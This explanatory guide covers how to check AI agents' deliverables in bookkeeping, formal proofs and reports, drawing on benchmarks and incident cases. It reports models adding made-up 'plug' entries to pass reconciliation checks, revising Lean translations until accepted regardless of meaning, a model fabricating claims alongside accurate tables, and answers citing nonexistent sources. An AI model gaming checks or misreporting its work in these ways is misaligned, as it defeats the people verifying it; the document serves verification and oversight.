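The opening balance plus these movements gives a closing balance of $2,640, which matches the bank statement. The next table shows what would happen if the agent made various mistakes.

| What the agent did | Entries | Closing balance | Balance sheet balances | Gap to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded everything correctly | 6 | $2,640 | Yes | None |
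| Typed 540 instead of 450 for the repair | 6 | $2,550 | Yes | $90 |
| Left out the software | 5 | $2,790 | Yes | $150 |
| Recorded the software as money received | 6 | $2,940 | Yes | $300 |
| Typed 830 for the rent and 30 for the supplies | 6 | $2,640 | Yes | None |
| Recorded the repair as new equipment | 6 | $2,640 | Yes | None |

The balance sheet balances in every row. Bookkeeping software records each payment twice, as money leaving the bank account and as whatever the money bought, so a mistyped amount goes into both places. Comparing the closing balance with the bank statement reveals three of the five mistakes, and counting the entries reveals one of those three.

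The size of the gap can help the checker find the mistake. If the gap is $150, the checker can look for a missing $150 payment. If the agent gets the direction of a payment wrong, the gap is twice the amount. Swapping two neighbouring digits always leaves a gap divisible by 9, because (10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*). If a swap leaves a gap of $90, the swapped digits are the hundreds and the tens and differ by one, and 540 is the only amount in the agent's ledger that fits. A gap divisible by 9 is only a clue, though, because leaving out the $900 customer payment would also produce one.

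The errors in rent and supplies cancel out, so the totals agree. A full reconciliation would reveal them, because neither $830 nor $30 matches an entry on the bank statement.

Even a full reconciliation would miss the repair that the agent recorded as equipment, because the bank statement shows that $450 left the account but not what it paid for. A repair is an expense and equipment is an asset, so the mistake raises September's reported profit from $640 to $1,090. To find it, the checker needs the invoice or a reason to be suspicious, such as an equipment purchase by a company that rarely buys any.

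In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes consistency checks as necessary but not sufficient, and often easy to implement. A failed check shows that something needs explaining, but passing rules out only the mistakes that would have made the check fail.

A gap isn't always caused by a mistake either. If a customer sends $300 on 30 September and the bank receives it on 2 October, a ledger that includes the payment in September will correctly show $2,940 at the end of the month, while the bank statement shows $2,640. Recording the software payment in the wrong direction would produce the same gap. The checker can tell the two apart by looking for the $300 on October's bank statement.

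### Where the second figure comes from

A check is much stronger if the second figure doesn't come from the agent. In the net revenue example, if the agent had forgotten to subtract returns, the regional figures would still have added up to the total, because all of them would have been too high. A total published by finance could have revealed the omission.

*Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) gives a small real example of an independent check. Moriarity, who owns a small software business with a partner, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prepare the business's 2025 accounts from a year of bank and payment records. The agent took under six minutes and reported $2,728.70 in cash at the end of the year. Moriarity then looked up the actual balances, and the $2,638.11 at the bank and $90.59 with Stripe, the payment processor, added up to exactly the agent's figure.

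The agent's other figures lead to the same amount. The business started the year with $1,822.96, made a profit of $14,905.74 and paid its owners $14,000, so

1,822.96 + 14,905.74 − 14,000 = 2,728.70.

This makes it unlikely that the agent dropped or invented a transaction. But Moriarity had asked for accrual accounts, which record income when the business earns it and costs when it incurs them. Profit and payments to the owners explain the whole change in cash, so the accounts contain no net adjustment for items such as subscriptions customers paid for in advance. That may be correct for such a simple business, but the cash balance would have matched even if it were wrong.

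The second figure can also be calculated beforehand. In *Can your agent balance these books?*, Thrift (2026) gave an agent a made-up bank statement with three transactions. Before the agent produced any reports, Thrift worked out that an opening balance of $1,000 and a profit of $1,958.50 should give a closing balance of $2,958.50. The agent reached the correct profit and closing balance after diagnosing and fixing one failure, though three transactions are a very easy test.

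### Plugs

A plug is an entry made only to force two totals to agree. Suppose the agent has typed 540 for the repair and finds that its ledger is $90 below the bank statement. It could compare the six entries with the statement and correct the amount, or it could add a plug called "Miscellaneous income, $90".

With the plug, the closing balance matches the bank. The profit is also right, but repair costs and income are both $90 too high, and the company appears to have received money that nobody paid. Counting the entries would reveal this plug because the ledger now has seven. If the agent instead reduced the rent from $800 to $710, the count would match too.

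An agent told to make the totals agree may add a plug, a single made-up entry equal to the difference, because that satisfies the instruction. Finding the real cause may mean rereading every document, and the agent may still fail, whereas a plug always makes the totals agree. A program that compares only the totals can't distinguish a plug from a real correction. The plug also removes the gap, which was the checker's best sign that something was wrong.

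Telling the agent to find and explain any difference is safer than telling it to make the totals agree. If the agent can't find the cause, it can then finish acceptably by reporting that $90 remains unexplained. If the bookkeeping software requires the totals to match, the agent can put the $90 in a suspense account, which accountants use for amounts they haven't yet explained. This entry also makes the totals agree, but its label shows the checker that a problem remains.

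### An agent that kept passing its checks

In July 2025, the AI research company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested agents that had to pass such checks month after month. AI models closed the monthly books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its financial data. The researchers compared the results with those of a certified public accountant.

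Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, the overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, then had trouble undoing the mistakes. As errors accumulated, the models stopped trying to correct them.

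The models had nevertheless been passing their reconciliation checks. Hacker News readers quoted Penrose's explanation (in a copy of the thread on frontpage) that the models invented transactions, or brought in unrelated ones, to make the numbers add up, even though their instructions explicitly forbade this. One commenter replied that human bookkeepers often create entries to make their books agree too, and another called these "plug entries".

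Plugs help explain how the books could pass the checks and still get worse. An invented payment from a customer can make the cash balance match the bank in March, but it also puts false income into the accounts. That income stays in the accounts in April, when the agent may add another false amount. If the monthly check covers only cash, errors can build up in every other account.

AccountingBench tested models that are now more than a year old, so its error rates don't describe current agents. But the check has the same weakness with any model, because an agent that can both see the target and edit the entries can make the entries match the target.

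### When the total and the entries disagree

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test that separates mistakes in the entries from mistakes in adding them up. A model receives a fictional business's opening balances, along with invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. It has to write the journal entries, which record each transaction, and report the final balance sheet. A program then applies the model's entries to the opening balances to calculate the balance sheet they imply.

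The researchers tested six models on 480 sets of documents that could be reconciled. For four of the models, the balance sheet calculated from the model's entries was correct 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the one the model reported. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap. Its entries led to the correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but it reported the correct one only 6.7% of the time. An agent can avoid most of these mistakes by having a program do the adding, for instance with live formulas. The checker can also compare the entries with the reported totals without knowing the right answer.

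This comparison can't show whether the entries are right. GPT-5's reported balance sheets were about as accurate as those calculated from its entries, but both were correct less than half the time. Grok-4.3 also had a smaller gap, but it submitted only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheets matched its entries while leaving out much of the business. Totals also can't show whether an entry cites the right supporting documents. In a smaller set of tests with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents.

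The researchers also showed three of the models their own mismatches. For example, the program might report that current assets were $48,500 on the submitted balance sheet but $51,300 when calculated from the entries. The program didn't give the correct answer. After the models had one chance to revise, their reported balance sheets were correct 30 to 33 percentage points more often.

But the feedback also made the models worse at noticing when the documents contradicted each other. In 23 cases, the researchers had planted a contradiction, such as an invoice whose total didn't match its items, and the right response was to identify it and not produce a balance sheet. With feedback, correct responses in these cases fell by 13 percentage points (about three cases) for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 points (about four) for Qwen 3 235B and 52 points (about twelve) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest drop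 could be due to chance.

Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile the figures instead of reporting the contradiction. This resembles the pressure that leads to plugs, although the models in this test weren't necessarily inventing transactions. It would probably help to have the agent look for and record contradictions between the documents before it sees whether its own totals agree, but the researchers didn't test this order.

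These were mostly small or older models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models, including several much stronger ones, on 160 month-end accounting tasks from ten fictional companies. Accountants wrote the grading criteria. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on the 61 reconciliation tasks.

No model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight of its attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. The researchers had kept the companies whose tasks earlier models did worst on, so agents should do better on ordinary bookkeeping. They had also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, so the scores don't measure how often an agent reports that it can't reconcile something.

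One of the published examples shows how an agent can pass every check and still miss the main error. A law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case. It had wrongly recorded the payment as an expense instead of an advance to the client, which is an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the firm's list of client advances with its main accounts and check whether costs were in the right category.

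The model reported that both records showed a balance of $0.00 and therefore agreed. According to Benchek and colleagues, it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. But an account that should contain $23,500 and contains nothing will also show zero. Three further comparisons also passed. The model found three mislabeled transactions, worth $2,950, but missed the $23,500 and concluded that the main accounts needed no correction. It had found the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that determined how to treat them.

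An agent may also identify a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict it in its final journal entry, as Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* notes. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 poor results from the three best models and found seven in which the model had worked something out correctly and later dropped or contradicted it. This would be less likely if a program added every discrepancy to a list as it found it and copied the list into the deliverable.

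### How to present the checks

An agent can deliver its checks as a short table. For the ledger with the mistyped repair, it might look like this.

| Check | Agent's figure | Other figure | Source of the other figure | Difference | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | 6 | 6 | September bank statement | 0 | 0 |
| Closing balance | $2,550 | $2,640 | September bank statement | $90, unexplained | $0 |
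| Sales | $2,100 | $2,100 | Invoice list kept by the sales team | $0 | $0 |
| Assets equal liabilities plus equity | $2,550 | $2,550 | The agent's own ledger | $0 | $0 |

The fourth column should name the source precisely enough for the checker to look up the figure. It also shows how strong each check is. The last check can reveal a bookkeeping error but can't confirm any amount, because both figures come from the agent's ledger. Without this column, "all checks passed" could mean that the agent only compared its own figures with each other.

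The difference column should show any unexplained amount, however small. A $5 gap may be one trivial mistake or a $1,005 mistake mostly offset by a $1,000 one. If the agent has an explanation, it should name the transaction behind it, such as the $300 that reached the bank in October, because the checker can't look up "timing difference" alone.

Someone should set the allowed difference before the work starts. An agent that finds a $90 gap and then chooses a tolerance of $100 has turned a failed check into a passed one without correcting anything. FinBalance used a limit of 0.01 for every balance sheet, and the accountants who designed APEX-Accounting set acceptable ranges in advance for answers that could legitimately differ because of rounding.

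For rounded figures, simple arithmetic shows how large a gap rounding can cause. The revenue agent's four regional figures and their total are in millions with two decimals, so rounding can change each of the five numbers by at most $5,000 and produce a combined gap of up to $25,000. Since the printed figures are in steps of $10,000, rounding can explain a visible gap of $0.01M or $0.02M, but not $0.03M. A 1% tolerance would be too loose because it would allow a gap of about $42,000.

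Rounding can hide errors from consistency checks. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed a number in some copies of financial statements from 43 large US companies, then asked AI models whether the statements were consistent. The best-calibrated model found every error in the unrounded statements but only 79% of them when the figures were rounded as they would be in a real report. It raised no false alarms in either version.

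Most of the other models raised far too many false alarms. In nine of the 14 completed runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. The instructions listed relations to check, but the statements didn't always include everything needed to check them. For example, a company's retained earnings, the profits it has kept over the years, should rise by its profit minus any dividend it paid. If the company paid a dividend and the check leaves it out, the check will fail even though nothing is wrong.

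A checker who sees false alarms in almost every report will soon start ignoring alarms. The agent should therefore use relations that hold exactly for the data it has, account for items such as dividends, and let a program compare the figures. If the data for a check are missing, the table should show that the agent couldn't do it.

The person who assigns the task has to decide which totals to give the agent. An agent that can see the bank's closing balance can use it to find its own mistakes, but it can also add a plug to match that balance. Holding back every total would prevent this, but would leave the checker to find mistakes that the agent could have corrected. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent some totals and keep others for the final check. For the September ledger, the manager could give the agent the bank statement and hold back the sales team's invoice total until the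 agent delivers the ledger.

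## Results delivered with a machine-checkable proof

The September accounts could pass every check and still be wrong. For some tasks, an agent can give stronger evidence by delivering a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the result without solving the problem again. If the certificate passes, the result is right, as long as the program tested the claim that the person checking cares about.

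### Two small certificates

Suppose an agent reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A checker with only this answer could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would find a divisor on the 23rd attempt. If the agent adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the checker needs only one multiplication. The advantage grows with the size of the number. No known method lets an ordinary computer recover two secret 300-digit primes from their product in a reasonable time, but multiplying them takes a tiny fraction of a second.

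A proposed solution to a set of equations can be checked the same way. Suppose an office bought 40 software licences for $1,480, some at $30 and the rest at $50, and the agent reports 26 of the cheaper kind and 14 of the more expensive kind. The checker puts these numbers into the equations and confirms that 26 + 14 = 40 and 26 × 30 + 14 × 50 = 1,480, without needing to know how the agent found them.

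A certificate supports only one particular claim. An agent can prove that a number isn't prime by giving its factors, but proving that 8,053 is prime takes a more complicated kind of certificate. Similarly, substituting 2 into *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 shows that 2 is a solution, but not that it is the only one (3 is another).

A certifying algorithm returns an easily checked witness with every answer. Suppose a program has to divide staff into two teams so that nobody is on a team with someone they can't work with. If this is possible, the program lists the teams, and the checker looks for conflicts within them. If it is impossible, the program can list an odd number of people who form a ring in which each person can't work with the next, such as Ana, Ben and Cara if no two of them can work together. Any division into two teams puts two neighbors in the ring on the same team. Such a ring exists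 whenever the division is impossible, so the program can support either answer.

The program that finds the answer can be full of bugs, or it can be a language model. Eigner and colleagues point out that its errors can make a check fail but can't make a false statement pass, so whoever checks the answer has to trust only the much simpler program that tests the witness.

### What a proof assistant does

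Most theorems have no certificate as short as a multiplication, so their certificate is a complete proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

The kernel could contain a bug too. Cook considers this very unlikely for Rocq, an older proof assistant, because people have put hundreds of PhD-years of work into it. Even with a bug, a false result would get through only if its proof happened to exploit that bug. He thinks it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing.

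One of the claims that Eigner and colleagues tested was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. It can be written in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : (6 : ℤ) ∣ (n : ℤ) ^ 3 - (n : ℤ)
```

A person checking the result can skip the proof, which comes after this line, but has to read the line itself and know what its symbols mean. The ℤ makes Lean subtract in the integers. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The choice makes no difference here, because *n*³ is never smaller than *n*. But Lean would accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers *a* and *b*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

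Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing `sorry`, or assume something by adding it as an axiom. Eigner and colleagues therefore accept a Lean proof only if it contains no `sorry` and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so this part of the check needs no mathematical skill. Their Lean run on three statements took 19 seconds.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

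On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results with a proof and 216 without. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

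The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs and claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, because the step with the wrong sign doesn't follow.

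Mathematicians have so far checked only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

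Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof lets mathematicians confirm such a result without having to understand the paper or find another proof. They can read the theorem's formal statement and run Lean, though this won't explain why the theorem is true.

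OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when it published ten results in a 249-page document. Each came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first in October as well. That would have let readers start with the results that are easiest to check.

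Formal proofs may have taken too much computing time to produce for every result. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. The October results took much less computing time, averaging the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

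### When Lean accepts a different statement

An accepted proof can also differ from the text it is supposed to verify, as happened with the Navier–Stokes solution. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that some intermediate results don't match.

One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5. This stronger assumption makes the Lean result weaker, so it doesn't prove the lemma as written. For another estimate, the Lean code uses a different argument to prove a different bound, which includes a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version.

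Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the main theorem or claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But as with the faulty factorisation, Lean's check doesn't cover the written argument. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true, provided that its formal statement is correct. But Lean has checked only the weaker version of the lemma, so anyone who wants to use the lemma in their own work can't rely on the Lean proof.

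A faulty definition can do more damage, because it may describe something that doesn't exist. In another of their examples, a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI translator that uses this function therefore sets *n* to 0, and Lean accepts a calculation based on that value. A business report could go wrong in the same way if a formula for the first month with sales above $1M returned January when no month qualified.

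These mismatches arise partly because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards keeping the original meaning. If a step in the paper is false, the system can succeed only by replacing it with something else, much as an agent that has to make two totals agree may add a made-up entry to cover the difference.

Using other AI models to check the translations doesn't reliably solve the problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, all of which Lean accepted. Other AI models had done most of the work of checking the translations against the textbooks. According to Meta, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, who took part in the Lean community's discussion of the project, looked for a correct formalisation among these and found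 none.

AI can still help find mismatches. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a problem. They also prove that no program can decide in every case whether a translation is possible without changing the meaning. A person can still compare one formal statement with one claim, and someone needs to do so.

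### What is left to read

A certificate therefore shifts the work of checking from the proof to the statement. How much time this saves depends on how hard the statement is to read. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's recent formal proof has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but a person can read the statement in a minute and let Lean check the proof.

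Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. For a well-known problem, experts can write and review the formal statement before any AI attempts a proof. They only have to do this once, and anyone can then use the statement to test every later attempt. But if an AI chooses its own question, it may also write the only formal statement. This may have happened with some of the October manuscripts. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself.

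The agent should put each formal statement and its definitions at the front of the deliverable, beside the claim in ordinary language, and list the axioms used. If the written argument also matters, the agent should show which formal result corresponds to each lemma and mark any lemma that differs from its formal version.

### Certificates outside mathematics

Certificates also exist for some business problems, mainly those that can be stated as exact rules. Suppose a workshop has 40 planks and 14 hours of labour. A table takes four planks and one hour and earns $30, while a chair takes two planks and one hour and earns $20. An agent recommends making six tables and eight chairs, for a profit of $340. The checker can easily confirm that this plan uses exactly 40 planks and 14 hours, but that doesn't show whether another plan would earn more.

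The agent can answer this with two more numbers, a value of $5 for each plank and $10 for each hour. The planks and time for a table are then worth 4 × 5 + 10 = $30, and those for a chair are worth 2 × 5 + 10 = $20, which are the profits on each product. So the profit from any plan equals the value of the planks and hours it uses. The workshop's 40 planks and 14 hours are worth 40 × 5 + 14 × 10 = $340 in total, so no plan can earn more than that.

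An agent can usually show that a delivery route works but may not be able to show that it is the shortest. A program can confirm that a van visits all 30 customers on time and drives 212 km. If the agent also delivers a proof that every possible route is at least 205 km long, the checker knows that the proposed route is at most 7 km longer than necessary, which may be good enough. Without that proof, the checker would have to take the 205 km figure on trust.

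Similarly, a program can check a staff schedule against every rule on working hours and qualifications. If the agent reports that no schedule satisfies the rules, it can sometimes give a short reason, for instance that Saturday night needs three nurses and only two are available.

As in mathematics, all these checks depend on the statement being right. If the manager forgot to mention that one nurse can't work nights, the schedule will pass the program's check even though it won't work on the ward. Cook saw a more serious example in collision avoidance software he looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its developers had formally verified the software, but only for objects flying at exactly constant speed and the same altitude, conditions in which, as Cook points out, nobody would need collision avoidance.

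Many deliverables have no certificate for the claim that matters. Eigner and colleagues put most results from statistics and simulation in this group, because tools can give strong numerical evidence for them but not an exact check. They also include most claims that a solution is the best possible, though the workshop's plan is an exception because its constraints are so simple. Claims about the world need data as well, and Lean can't show that the returns table behind the $4.21M is complete. A sales forecast or an explanation of why revenue fell is even further from having a certificate, because no set of formal rules determines whether it is right.

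## Deliverables that look checkable but are not

Some deliverables have links, formulas, quotations or ticks that make them look checkable, but following these up doesn't test the claims. For example, a footnote may cite a book that doesn't exist, or an automatic test may pass whether or not the figure is right.

If the net revenue query had left out returns, a checker could have found the error by reading it, but a mark that leads nowhere gives the checker no way to find one. Such a mark shows that the claim lacks support. The claim may still be true, since a figure with an invented source can be correct.

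A dead link in a footnote doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. The address may contain a typing error, the page may have moved, or the agent may have made up the address, and the reader can't tell which from the footnote. Finding out requires the agent's log or a conversation with the people who used the agent.

### Seven types and a quick test for each

| What the checker sees | What is wrong | Quickest test |
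|---|---|---|
| A script attached to an average of 4.3 days | It prints 4.9, because the 4.3 came from an earlier version | Run it and compare the numbers |
| `=ROUND(968000,0)` in a revenue forecast | The formula only wraps a typed number | Change the growth rate and see whether the cell changes |
| An exact quotation that fixes prices until March 2028 | The clause covers only spare parts | Read the paragraph around it |
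| A footnote with an author, publisher and page numbers | The book doesn't exist | Search for the exact title |
| "All tests passed" | The agent wrote the tests from the same misreading as the code | Work out one small case by hand |
| A green tick beside every figure | Nobody has stated what a tick means | Change a figure and see whether the tick disappears |
| A 900-page log of everything the agent did | Each figure's source is in there somewhere | Pick one figure and allow two minutes to find its source |

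Constants wrapped in formulas can be hard to spot. The results of `=ROUND(968000,0)` and `=D5*0+968000` don't change when the growth rate does, but a program that counts formulas treats the first as live. For the second, Excel draws an arrow from the units sold to the revenue cell, so tracing the calculation seems to work.

A test based on a misreading is worse, because rerunning it never reveals the mistake. If an agent thinks net revenue is gross revenue minus discounts, when returns should also be subtracted, it will write both the query and the test with the same error. For a $100 order with a $10 discount and $20 of returns, the query gives $90, and the test passes because it checks for $90. A checker who works out the answer before opening the test will get $70.

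Some problems from earlier sections also produce work that appears to pass a check: a plug figure that makes two totals agree, a quotation with altered words, and a formal proof of a slightly different statement.

### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that enforces welfare rules. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

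The department's staff had looked at the footnotes before then. On 1 July they sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Clicking on links could not expose the invented books, because their footnotes gave only a title, a publisher, a year and page numbers.

An academic who knew the field noticed the errors and told a journalist, who wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. According to the enquiry, which the department also released, the report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The journalist wrote that the report used the article to support a design Carney had argued against in it,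 but Deloitte disputed that reading. Five days later the journalist sent the department more errors. The report attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and it gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

It took an expert to start the enquiry, but anyone could have found the missing books by searching for their titles.

In its first proposed statement to the press, Deloitte said that a few titles "did not fully match" their sources. In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released, it explained that staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations according to a style guide. A citation to an invented book can fully comply with a style guide, which requires a publisher and page numbers but no proof that the book exists. Staff had reviewed the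 AI's output but corrected only some of the errors.

The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release that cites a Senate hearing. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026, according to the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

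Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That may be true, but it suggests that some of the footnotes had never supported them. Deloitte proposed replacing one invented article, about responsibility and behaviour in the social security system, with a real article about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. If that replacement didn't change the finding, the finding didn't depend on the original citation.

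The released documents also include a line-by-line check of the references, in which the reviewer marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". The check shows why a verdict needs a stated rule. Deloitte had cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017 when it was number 2. The reviewer flagged the error in three footnotes but marked the same citation "Accurate" in two others. The check also has no column for whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

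### Larger cases in 2026

KPMG, another large consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and other organisations objected to its claims about how they used AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed correctly to their source (The Indian Express, *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*). It judged the others misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify. Nearly half of the report's claims were false, unsupported or attributed to the wrong source. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the organisations' objections don't depend on its count.

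A month earlier, EY had withdrawn a Canadian study of loyalty programmes that cited a nonexistent McKinsey report, according to The Indian Express's *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Canadian healthcare report in which Deloitte attributed fake studies to real researchers. Confirming that the researcher exists would not expose such a citation.

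South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources were invented, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. In a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. These are cases that somebody caught, so they don't show how common the problem is.

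### An audit that asked for receipts

In those reports, a bad citation was often the first sign of trouble. An agent can also mix accurate figures with unsupported claims, which is harder to notice.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, argues that a model's citation is only a pointer, and that users need "receipts", pointers that another person can verify against a stored file. Sánchez wrote fictional finance and insurance documents and asked six leading models 41 questions about them. Each model attempted each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder, which also contained irrelevant ones. Each time, it had to give an answer, its confidence and a list of the files it had used.

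With the full folder, accuracy fell by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much. Two of the questions were faulty, and without them the fall in accuracy is clear for only two of the six models. Stated confidence was a poor guide to errors. Of the 167 wrong answers with a confidence score, 72% had a score of at least 80 out of 100, though a provisional regrading reduces that share to about half.

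The accuracy scores depend only on the answer, not on the files listed as evidence. Sánchez does not report how many correct answers had listed files that were missing or irrelevant.

The audit's clearest example of unsupported claims was accidental. On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, one of the models in the test. The model presented accurate tables from the result files together with three invented claims. It misdescribed what one script did, claimed that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps, and based a list of likely criticisms on a study design it hadn't checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. When challenged, the model replied that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the claims.

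This is a single case, and the model's admission is weak evidence of why it happened, since it is another unsupported statement from the same model. But the case shows how a checker could go wrong. Someone who compared a few numbers with the result files would have found them all correct, and might then have trusted the text around them. If they had opened the script, they would have seen that the text described it falsely.

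Sánchez acknowledges that the paper's own verification has limits too. A ledger links 420 table entries to their source files. A program confirmed that all 420 match, and a separate report records them as mechanically verified, but no independent person has signed them off. The match shows that Sánchez copied the numbers correctly, but it couldn't reveal a fault in one answer key, which required a detail that the question hadn't asked for. Of the 36 attempts at that question, 12 were marked correct, all from three models that included the detail unprompted.

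Sánchez also argues that a receipt is useless if the reader can't open the file. Outside readers can't open some of the files behind this paper, because the public archive leaves out the raw results, partly for copyright reasons, and the record of the invented claims is available to reviewers only on request.

### Correct answers without a source

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports correct answers that had no visible source. Ten agents were given 70 questions about US Treasury publications, which were stored as 1,435 scanned files. The agents had to find the right file, read the page, name the files they had used and reply with one figure. Each agent tried each question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of its attempts correct.

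A program marked only the number, so four correct answers from Grok 4.7 counted even though their figures appeared in nothing its tools had returned. These were roughly one in ten of Grok's 38 or so correct answers. About half of its failed attempts also contained figures that its tools had not returned, and one reply cited a file that doesn't exist.

Tambi and colleagues also examined 27 correct answers from attempts in which the agent had visited websites outside the archive. In 13 of them, the agent had taken its figures from another copy of a volume, a statute or the benchmark's own materials. They counted these 13 as failures, which nobody could have detected from the answers alone because the answers were correct.

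A real source can also lead to a wrong answer. One question was how much the Census Bureau's spending on salaries and expenses grew between 1979 and 1980. The printed subtotal for 1979 is $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. Eight of 30 attempts used the printed subtotal and gave 9.13% instead of 9.11%. A checker who opened the cited page would find the subtotal there and approve the answer, unless they also added up the rows.

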